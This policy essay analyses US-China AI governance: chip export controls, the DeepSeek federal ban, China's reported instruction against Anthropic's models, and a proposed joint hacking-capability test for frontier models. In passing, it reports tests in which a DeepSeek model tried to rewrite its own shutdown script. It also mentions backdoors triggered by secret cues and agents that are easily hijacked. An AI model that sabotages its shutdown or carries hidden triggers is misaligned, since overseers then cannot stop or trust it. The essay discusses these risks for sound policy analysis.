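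On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, BIS issued a 132-page rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule aims to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences because the Commerce Department thinks chips are more likely to leak from those countries. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

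BIS has a fair case for closing this gap, because banning chip sales to a company does little if the company can rent the chips in Malaysia. But the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays needs a licence, while an American company training a model that can hack a power station does not.

The timing also weakened the security argument. US officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the ban on selling the best chips to China as an attempt to keep an edge in AI. It also reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore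 company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If officials delay a control to preserve good relations, Beijing will reasonably think they can also tighten one for reasons other than security.

### Can Washington deny chips and ask for safety?

In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the safety talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had pressed most consistently to reopen.

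There is some historical support for keeping the subjects apart. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. During those years Washington and Moscow also agreed to limit their missiles and then to destroy thousands of them. The chip controls haven't stopped the AI talks either, since the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" three days after the November rule. Keeping the subjects separate also protects the incident channel, because a warning about an AI system attacking banks is useful whatever happens to chip sales.

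The Cold War treaties limited missiles, while CoCom mostly restricted goods such as computers and machine tools. An AI safety rule that capped training would limit computing power, which the chip controls also withhold. Beijing would be promising not to use computing power that Washington was already trying to keep from it, and it would see the rule and the controls as parts of one policy.

The controls also protect the American lead, which lets American companies delay for safety tests with little competitive harm. That makes it easier for Washington to bind its own companies, but it gives Beijing less evidence that the United States will make sacrifices for safety.

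The United States can deny China chips and still cooperate with it on safety where each side benefits even if the other is insincere, as with incident alerts. The two policies conflict once a safety rule limits training or release. Washington could reduce the conflict by promising not to use results from safety tests or inspections as a reason for new chip controls. Without that promise, Beijing would have to worry that its honest answers were helping US officials write the next export rule.

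### Do the two governments limit themselves?

Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind. Both governments have since restricted some of their own companies' models, so each can cite limits it has imposed at home.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced American models before their release if the companies agree, as reported in PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials will use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, and may have access for up to 30 days. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

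Ten days later the government used export law. After an order on 12 June, Anthropic switched off its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (*US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and institutions (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, Reuters report published by CNA, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

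MacCarthy called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". It did involve some sacrifice, since Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for two weeks or more, including customers in allied countries whom a purely protectionist government would have wanted to keep. But the restrictions were aimed at foreign users, American organisations regained access first, and the restrictions ended within 18 days, so Beijing could easily see them as a government's attempt to keep a weapon from its rival.

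The June vetting order is closer to self-restraint because it covers American companies' releases to everybody. If every American model waited a month, the average lead of publicly available American models over Chinese ones would shrink noticeably, from seven months to about six. But companies could keep using the models for their own research during the wait, so their internal lead might not shrink at all. The order is also voluntary, so no company has to comply. The signal would be much stronger if Congress made the wait compulsory and extended it to models that companies use only internally.

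China's restrictions raise similar doubts. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the strongest Chinese models, for reasons including national security and keeping control of the technology (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Webster noted that Xi Jinping called that month for both open source and "security and controllability", and judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

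On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict, 23 of them related to AI, including large language models. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the list routine and not directed at any country. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly.

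A safety motive could explain this, because published weights are harder to control and Beijing would lose influence abroad by restricting them. But a government that cared only about keeping its technology at home would draft much the same list. A rule meant for safety would also cover publication inside China, where a criminal can download the same file.

DeepSeek's own policy, published on 3 December, comes nearer to a safety rule. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model cleared for the company's online service will need separate approval before DeepSeek publishes its weights, and that DeepSeek will compare it with the strongest available open-weight model and with leading closed ones. The policy followed tests by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and 12% with them.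 Comparing a model with existing ones is a sensible way to judge how much danger its release adds, but it could loosen the standard each time a competitor publishes a more dangerous model. The policy is also a company promise that neither Washington nor Beijing can yet enforce.

### What each side could offer in return

Shared safety tools are the easiest offer to make. Tests for shutdown sabotage, or methods of protecting model weights from theft, would make a rival's models safer without making them much more capable. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did something similar in the 1990s, when they worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The work stopped after a 1999 US congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. An AI exchange could face the same accusation, so the two sides should publish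 the tools they share so that anyone can check that they contain no secrets. Tools alone are unlikely to persuade a government to accept burdensome limits, because they don't give it access to markets or computing power.

Each country could offer something more valuable by letting the other's developers sell any model that had passed the joint test. Chinese companies would gain a secure place in the American market, where many businesses already use their models. American companies would gain entry to China, which has approved no American models. MacCarthy reported that Chinese authorities had told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allowed American surveillance.

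The June shutdown weakened the American side of that offer. MacCarthy said it revealed an effective "kill switch", and argued that other countries would now be reluctant to depend entirely on American models. The fuel reserve in Kazakhstan is valuable because no single supplier controls it, which suggests a remedy. Washington could promise a year's notice before cutting off a tested model, except after an incident that both governments recognised. Developers could also place a working copy of the model for hospitals and power companies in a third country that both sides trusted. American companies would worry about theft, so they might offer an older model.

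Chips are the offer Beijing would value most. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how exported chips are used could replace some country-wide bans, letting American companies sell more while still preventing dangerous uses. Such a trade could satisfy Washington if its concern is what Chinese companies do with the chips, but not if its concern is keeping the American lead, because a well-behaved Chinese laboratory with more chips would still catch up. Offering chips in exchange for verified use would therefore be credible evidence that Washington is worried about misuse, since the offer would put that lead at risk. Refusing would be weaker evidence that safety is a pretext, since some officials sincerely believe that the American lead itself keeps the world safe.

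Washington could sell the chips in stages to limit the risk. Suppose it agreed to sell 40,000 chips in four batches, six months apart, as long as inspectors found that the computing in the data centre matched what its owner had declared. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the first 10,000 would need about 290 days to train a model that takes 10^26 operations, while all 40,000 would need about 72 days. If China threw the inspectors out after the first batch, Washington would have several months to respond before the chips could produce such a model. Today's monitoring devices are weak, which is another reason to start small.

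The trade has the same weakness as the waiver for India. A Chinese company could do harmless work on the inspected American chips and move its dangerous work to Huawei chips elsewhere, just as India could burn imported uranium and save its own for bombs. The inspections would have to cover every large data centre in China, and Beijing would be unlikely to agree unless they covered every large data centre in the United States too.

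## Three measures put through the procedure

Most AI measures now in force require far less than inspecting every large data centre. The United States has banned one Chinese company's products from some government computers, and China has reportedly told users to remove one American company's. A rival can judge either measure by asking seven questions. What risk does it address, and on what evidence? Are similar risks treated the same way? Would a milder measure work? What triggers the measure? Who writes the tests? How can others check compliance? And what obligations does the proposing government itself accept?

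### DeepSeek on federal computers

On 24 July 2026 the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The department made the order public only on 19 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" but not national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

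Mullin's first reason was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where security agencies have wide legal access to private companies' systems, so the Chinese government could read whatever a federal employee types. He also said that the service collects personal details and may track users' devices, that the models "may contain malware," and that researchers had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

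This is enough evidence against the service that DeepSeek runs. Nobody disputes where the servers are, and under the reasoning in *EC–Hormones* a government may act on a risk without showing that it is large.

The case is much weaker for copies that agencies run themselves. An agency can download the weights and run them on a server with no internet connection, so nothing typed into the model reaches China. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) observed that the order covers more than the hosted services it discusses. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an audit written by an AI system, found that the order never mentions weights or defines "implementations". The order probably still covers local copies, because a tool built on downloaded weights is the most obvious kind of third-party product.

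A local copy could still be dangerous, because some older file formats for weights can run hidden code when opened, and a developer could train a model to misbehave on a secret cue. But the only research Mullin cited for the malware warning concerned the iPhone app. Japan made a similar mistake when it assessed apples together with nursery plants.

The order could have cited better evidence. CAISI had found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than agents built on American models, and that weakness is in the weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order cites neither of the government's two published evaluations of DeepSeek's models.

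### Which products escape the order

DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the order, although US officials also worry about Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). Chinese law gives the authorities the same power over all three companies, so their hosted services carry much the same risk.

There may be an innocent explanation, since the 2018 law behind the order lets the government exclude suppliers one at a time. The government has also used the law against a company outside China. The first published order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from purchases by intelligence agencies, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. But the innocent explanation becomes weaker the longer Kimi and Qwen stay off the list.

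Representative John Moolenaar's bill would ban all "foreign adversary" models from federal systems. It would treat Chinese companies alike, but only because it bans models by nationality. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) also quotes him accusing DeepSeek of subverting controls on the chips that "keep America ahead of the CCP". Beijing will read that as a sign of a commercial motive.

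The measure doesn't cover American models either, although some of Mullin's worries about data collection apply to them too, as Johnson noted. The different treatment is easier to defend here, because an American agency can sue an American supplier and Beijing can't secretly order that supplier to hand over data.

Washington has also excluded an American developer, but for a different reason. In early 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Defense Department disagreed over limits on the department's use of it (Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk through a process previously used only for foreign companies, according to giga.law's *Trump Orders U.S. Agencies to Stop Using Anthropic's Products*. If officials use the label to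 punish a supplier that won't accept their terms, Beijing has less reason to believe that the label indicates a security flaw.

Diplomacy has also affected how Washington treats DeepSeek. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald in June 2026 said that officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist in 2025, but had delayed listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. That list restricts what Americans may sell to a company, so it addresses a different risk than the July order does. Still, Beijing can reasonably conclude that Washington's action against DeepSeek is negotiable.

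### A government as a customer

A government choosing its own software deserves more latitude than one regulating a market. It pays any extra cost of the replacement itself, and it leaves everyone else free to choose differently. The main WTO rules against favouring domestic products make an exception for goods that governments buy for their own use. A separate agreement opens some government contracts to foreign bidders, but China has not yet joined it, despite negotiating to do so since 2007.

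Other governments have made similar choices. South Korea, which has no global AI lead to protect, restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. Texas went further in January 2026, adding hardware, software and AI affiliated with China to its list of technologies prohibited for state employees and devices (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026)).

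The latitude should be narrower when the order affects other customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, reported that tracking third-party products built on DeepSeek would be a major challenge. Suppose a software company has $10 million in sales, $500,000 of it to federal agencies. Keeping a separate version for the agencies would cost $300,000 a year, while replacing DeepSeek in every copy would cost $100,000. The company will replace it everywhere, so an order that covers 5% of its sales will also remove DeepSeek from the copies its other customers use.

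A milder order would ban DeepSeek's own service and apps everywhere, but allow local copies on closed systems once testers had checked them for hijacking and planted flaws. The existing order allows exceptions, but an agency had to ask within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. Evidence that a local copy is safe would not be enough by itself. Counting from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably knew in time, but some of their suppliers may not have.

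DeepSeek can do little to get off the list. The 2018 law lets it object and go to a federal appeals court, which is more recourse than the United States gave shrimp exporters in the 1990s. But the order includes no test that DeepSeek could pass to regain access.

### China's reply

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry went further, accusing Washington of imposing discriminatory restrictions, ignoring the consensus between the two presidents and abusing its powers to suppress Chinese companies (Zhang, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, in the state newspaper Global Times, 2026).

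Neither reported statement addresses Mullin's main point, that Chinese authorities could obtain the data on DeepSeek's servers. The ministries' objection would have been much harder to dismiss if they had conceded that a foreign government may avoid those servers and asked why it also bans copies of the model that never contact them.

Ma Jihua, an analyst whom Zhang quoted, expects Washington to use procurement bans to raise the political risk for American companies that use Chinese models. But Ma thinks the order would do little to slow the spread of published models, because anyone can run them independently. Many American businesses already use Chinese models, so how they respond matters more than DeepSeek's sales to the US government.

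### What Beijing restricts

China has its own measure against an American developer, an instruction to remove Anthropic's models. MacCarthy reported the instruction in July but didn't name the agency that issued it or the security flaws it cited. Without those details, outsiders can't check the evidence and Anthropic can't fix the problem.

The worry behind the Chinese instruction is as reasonable as Mullin's. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, so Chinese users can't run a local copy and must send their requests to servers that the company controls. Washington could order Anthropic to hand over that data. On this point, the Chinese instruction fits its stated risk better than the American order does.

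It has the same weakness on like treatment. OpenAI and Google are also subject to American law, and MacCarthy reported no such instruction about their models, though he expected a wider crackdown. He wrote that Chinese authorities had tolerated researchers and companies using American models through foreign proxy servers. American AI companies officially refuse Chinese users, so Anthropic loses few legal sales, but Chinese developers may gain the customers who leave.

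Beijing would deserve the same latitude as Washington if its instruction covered only government offices. An instruction to users in general needs more justification, and a narrower one could cover only users who handle sensitive data. Beijing's instruction also doesn't protect Chinese users' data from their own government, just as Mullin's order doesn't address American surveillance.

China's October draft export restrictions, which cover large language models, answer fewer of the questions. The Commerce Ministry describes the list as routine, which doesn't identify a danger, and the list would not stop a criminal inside China from downloading a model.

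The restriction would also be a poor tool for slowing American rivals, because the best closed models are ahead of anything Chinese companies publish. It would mainly hurt companies and researchers in other countries who depend on free Chinese models, and the Chinese developers who want to reach them.

China's list is still a draft, so officials could add a safety condition. They could allow exports of any model that scores below an agreed threshold for hacking skill, and apply the same threshold to publication inside China.

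### A rule for models from any country

A rule built around such a mark might read as follows:

1. Before wide release, a developer must submit any model trained with more than 10^24 operations for screening, wherever the developer is based. Wide release means publishing the weights or giving more than 10,000 people access.
2. American and Chinese laboratories give the model the same 400 hacking tasks, with its safeguards off. Each country writes half the tasks. A model that solves 180 or more must take a full test. A developer may pay for another 400 tasks, in which case the limit is 372 out of 800.
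3. In the full test, the laboratories make 300 attempts to break into a simulated company network, using only the skills of an amateur and the version of the model that the public will get. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers may remove the safeguards first. More than 15 successes is a fail.
4. If neither laboratory reports a fail within 30 days, the developer may release the model. If they disagree, a laboratory in a third country chosen in advance decides within 14 days.
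5. For 180 days after a fail, the developer may give the model only to vetted users, and both countries use the same criteria for vetting. The developer gets written reasons and may ask for a retest at any time.
6. Each government accepts tests by another country's laboratory if that laboratory and its own, working separately, have named the same three most dangerous models out of ten. It must answer a request for recognition within 60 days.
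7. The developer publishes a hash of the model it submits, and the testers may check that the released model matches it. Both countries' developers come under the rule on the same day.
8. The rule expires after 12 months unless both governments publish the results and a new risk assessment, and agree to renew it. They also review the marks and the 10^24 floor.

The rule is close to MacCarthy's proposal for testing all models, but it covers only hacking, and most models would take only the short test. The full test measures a result, so a developer can pass by filtering requests, removing hacking material from the training data or using a method nobody has thought of yet. The 180 days give software companies time to patch their flaws first.

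The weakest part is the evidence for the marks. Suppose experts in both countries think a model becomes dangerous when it solves about half the screening tasks. They would have to show this by comparing models' scores with what amateurs can do using those models, and publish the comparison. Otherwise, Beijing could suspect that Washington had chosen a mark to catch Chinese models, or the reverse.

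### Three developers take the test

Alder is an American company that keeps its weights secret. Birch is Chinese and Cedar is Canadian, and both plan to publish their weights. Canada's laboratory has already matched the results of the American and Chinese laboratories on the ten sample models, so Cedar can take its tests in Canada.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
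| Screening score | 300 of 400 (75%) | 272 of 400 (68%) | 188 of 400 (47%) |
| Margin of error | ±4 points | ±5 points | ±5 points |
| Score after a second draw | Not requested | Not requested | 364 of 800 (45.5%, ±3.5 points) |
| Successful break-ins | 6 of 300 (2%) | 33 of 300 (11%) | Not tested |
| Result | Wide release within 30 days | Vetted users only for 180 days | Wide release |

Cedar's first score is below 50%, but the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 52%. With a cutoff of 200 tasks, a model with a true rate of 50% would avoid the full test about half the time. The rule therefore sets the cutoff at 180, and such a model would score lower than that only about 2% of the time. As a result, some less capable models have to take a full test they don't need.

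The second draw lets Cedar settle the doubt. The combined result of 364 is below the limit of 372, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would score that low less than 1% of the time. Allowing a second draw does raise the chance of missing a dangerous model, but that chance is still only about 4% in total for a model at 50%.

Birch solved 120 of the 200 American tasks and 152 of the 200 Chinese ones. Its score on either half alone would have required it to take the full test, so neither government can blame the other's questions for that requirement. Its 33 successes out of 300 on the full test are clear evidence that its true success rate is above 5%, since a model with a 5% rate would do that well far less than 1% of the time.

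Beijing might still object that the public gets Alder's model about six months before Birch's, even though Alder's is better at hacking. Washington could answer that an amateur using Alder's filtered service rarely succeeds, and that an American company publishing the same weights as Birch would also have to wait. Birch could also release its model sooner through its own filtered service if that version passed the test.

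But American chip controls would make such a service harder for Birch to run, so Washington would have a stronger answer if it licensed enough chips for the service.

Theft is a more serious objection. A criminal who stole Alder's weights could remove the filters and would have the most dangerous of the three models. The rule doesn't cover this because Alder could lose the weights before it releases anything. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Fixing both gaps would require a separate duty to protect the weights and contain the model, starting when training ends. That duty would fall mainly on the closed American laboratories, so it would also make the rule less one-sided.

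### How the measures compare

| Question | US order on DeepSeek | China's reported instruction on Anthropic | China's draft export list | Drafted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and evidence | Passes for the hosted service, fails for local copies | Reasonable worry, no evidence given | Fails, because officials named no danger | Partly passes, because the marks need evidence |
| Like treatment | Fails, because Kimi and Qwen escape | Fails if other American models escape | Fails, because it ignores the same risk at home | Passes on nationality, disputed on open and closed models |
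| Least restriction | Passes for the hosted service, fails for local copies | Fails if it covers all users | Fails as a safety rule | Passes, though 180 days is open to dispute |
| Trigger | A named company | A named company | Type of technology and a foreign recipient | Measured ability, above a computation floor |
| Who writes the tests | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Both governments |
| Checking compliance | Agencies search their own systems | Hard, because users can hide behind proxies | Foreigners can see whether weights appear online | Hashes and checks on released models |
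| What the proposer accepts | Possibly higher costs, but no limits on American models | Loss of a useful tool, but no limits on Chinese models | Less influence abroad for its own developers | The same rule for its own developers |

There is a reasonable defence of the American order on local copies. No test can rule out a hidden instruction that a secret cue would trigger, and a government need not wait for proof before keeping a suspect supplier out of its tax records. This argument is good for sensitive systems, but it applies equally to Kimi and Qwen, and it is much weaker for an isolated computer that summarises public documents.

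The failures on like treatment may be too harsh for the first few months, because a government has to start with some companies before others. Washington and Beijing could each settle the question by publishing the criteria they used and a date for reviewing the other companies that meet them.

The drafted rule would be a more convincing offer from Beijing than from Washington. American companies already accept up to 30 days of voluntary government vetting, so the rule would add little burden for them, and Beijing would learn little about Washington's motives from the offer. Beijing, by contrast, would be offering to delay its own open-weight developers by months. Washington could make its offer more convincing by including the duty to protect secret weights and contain internal models.
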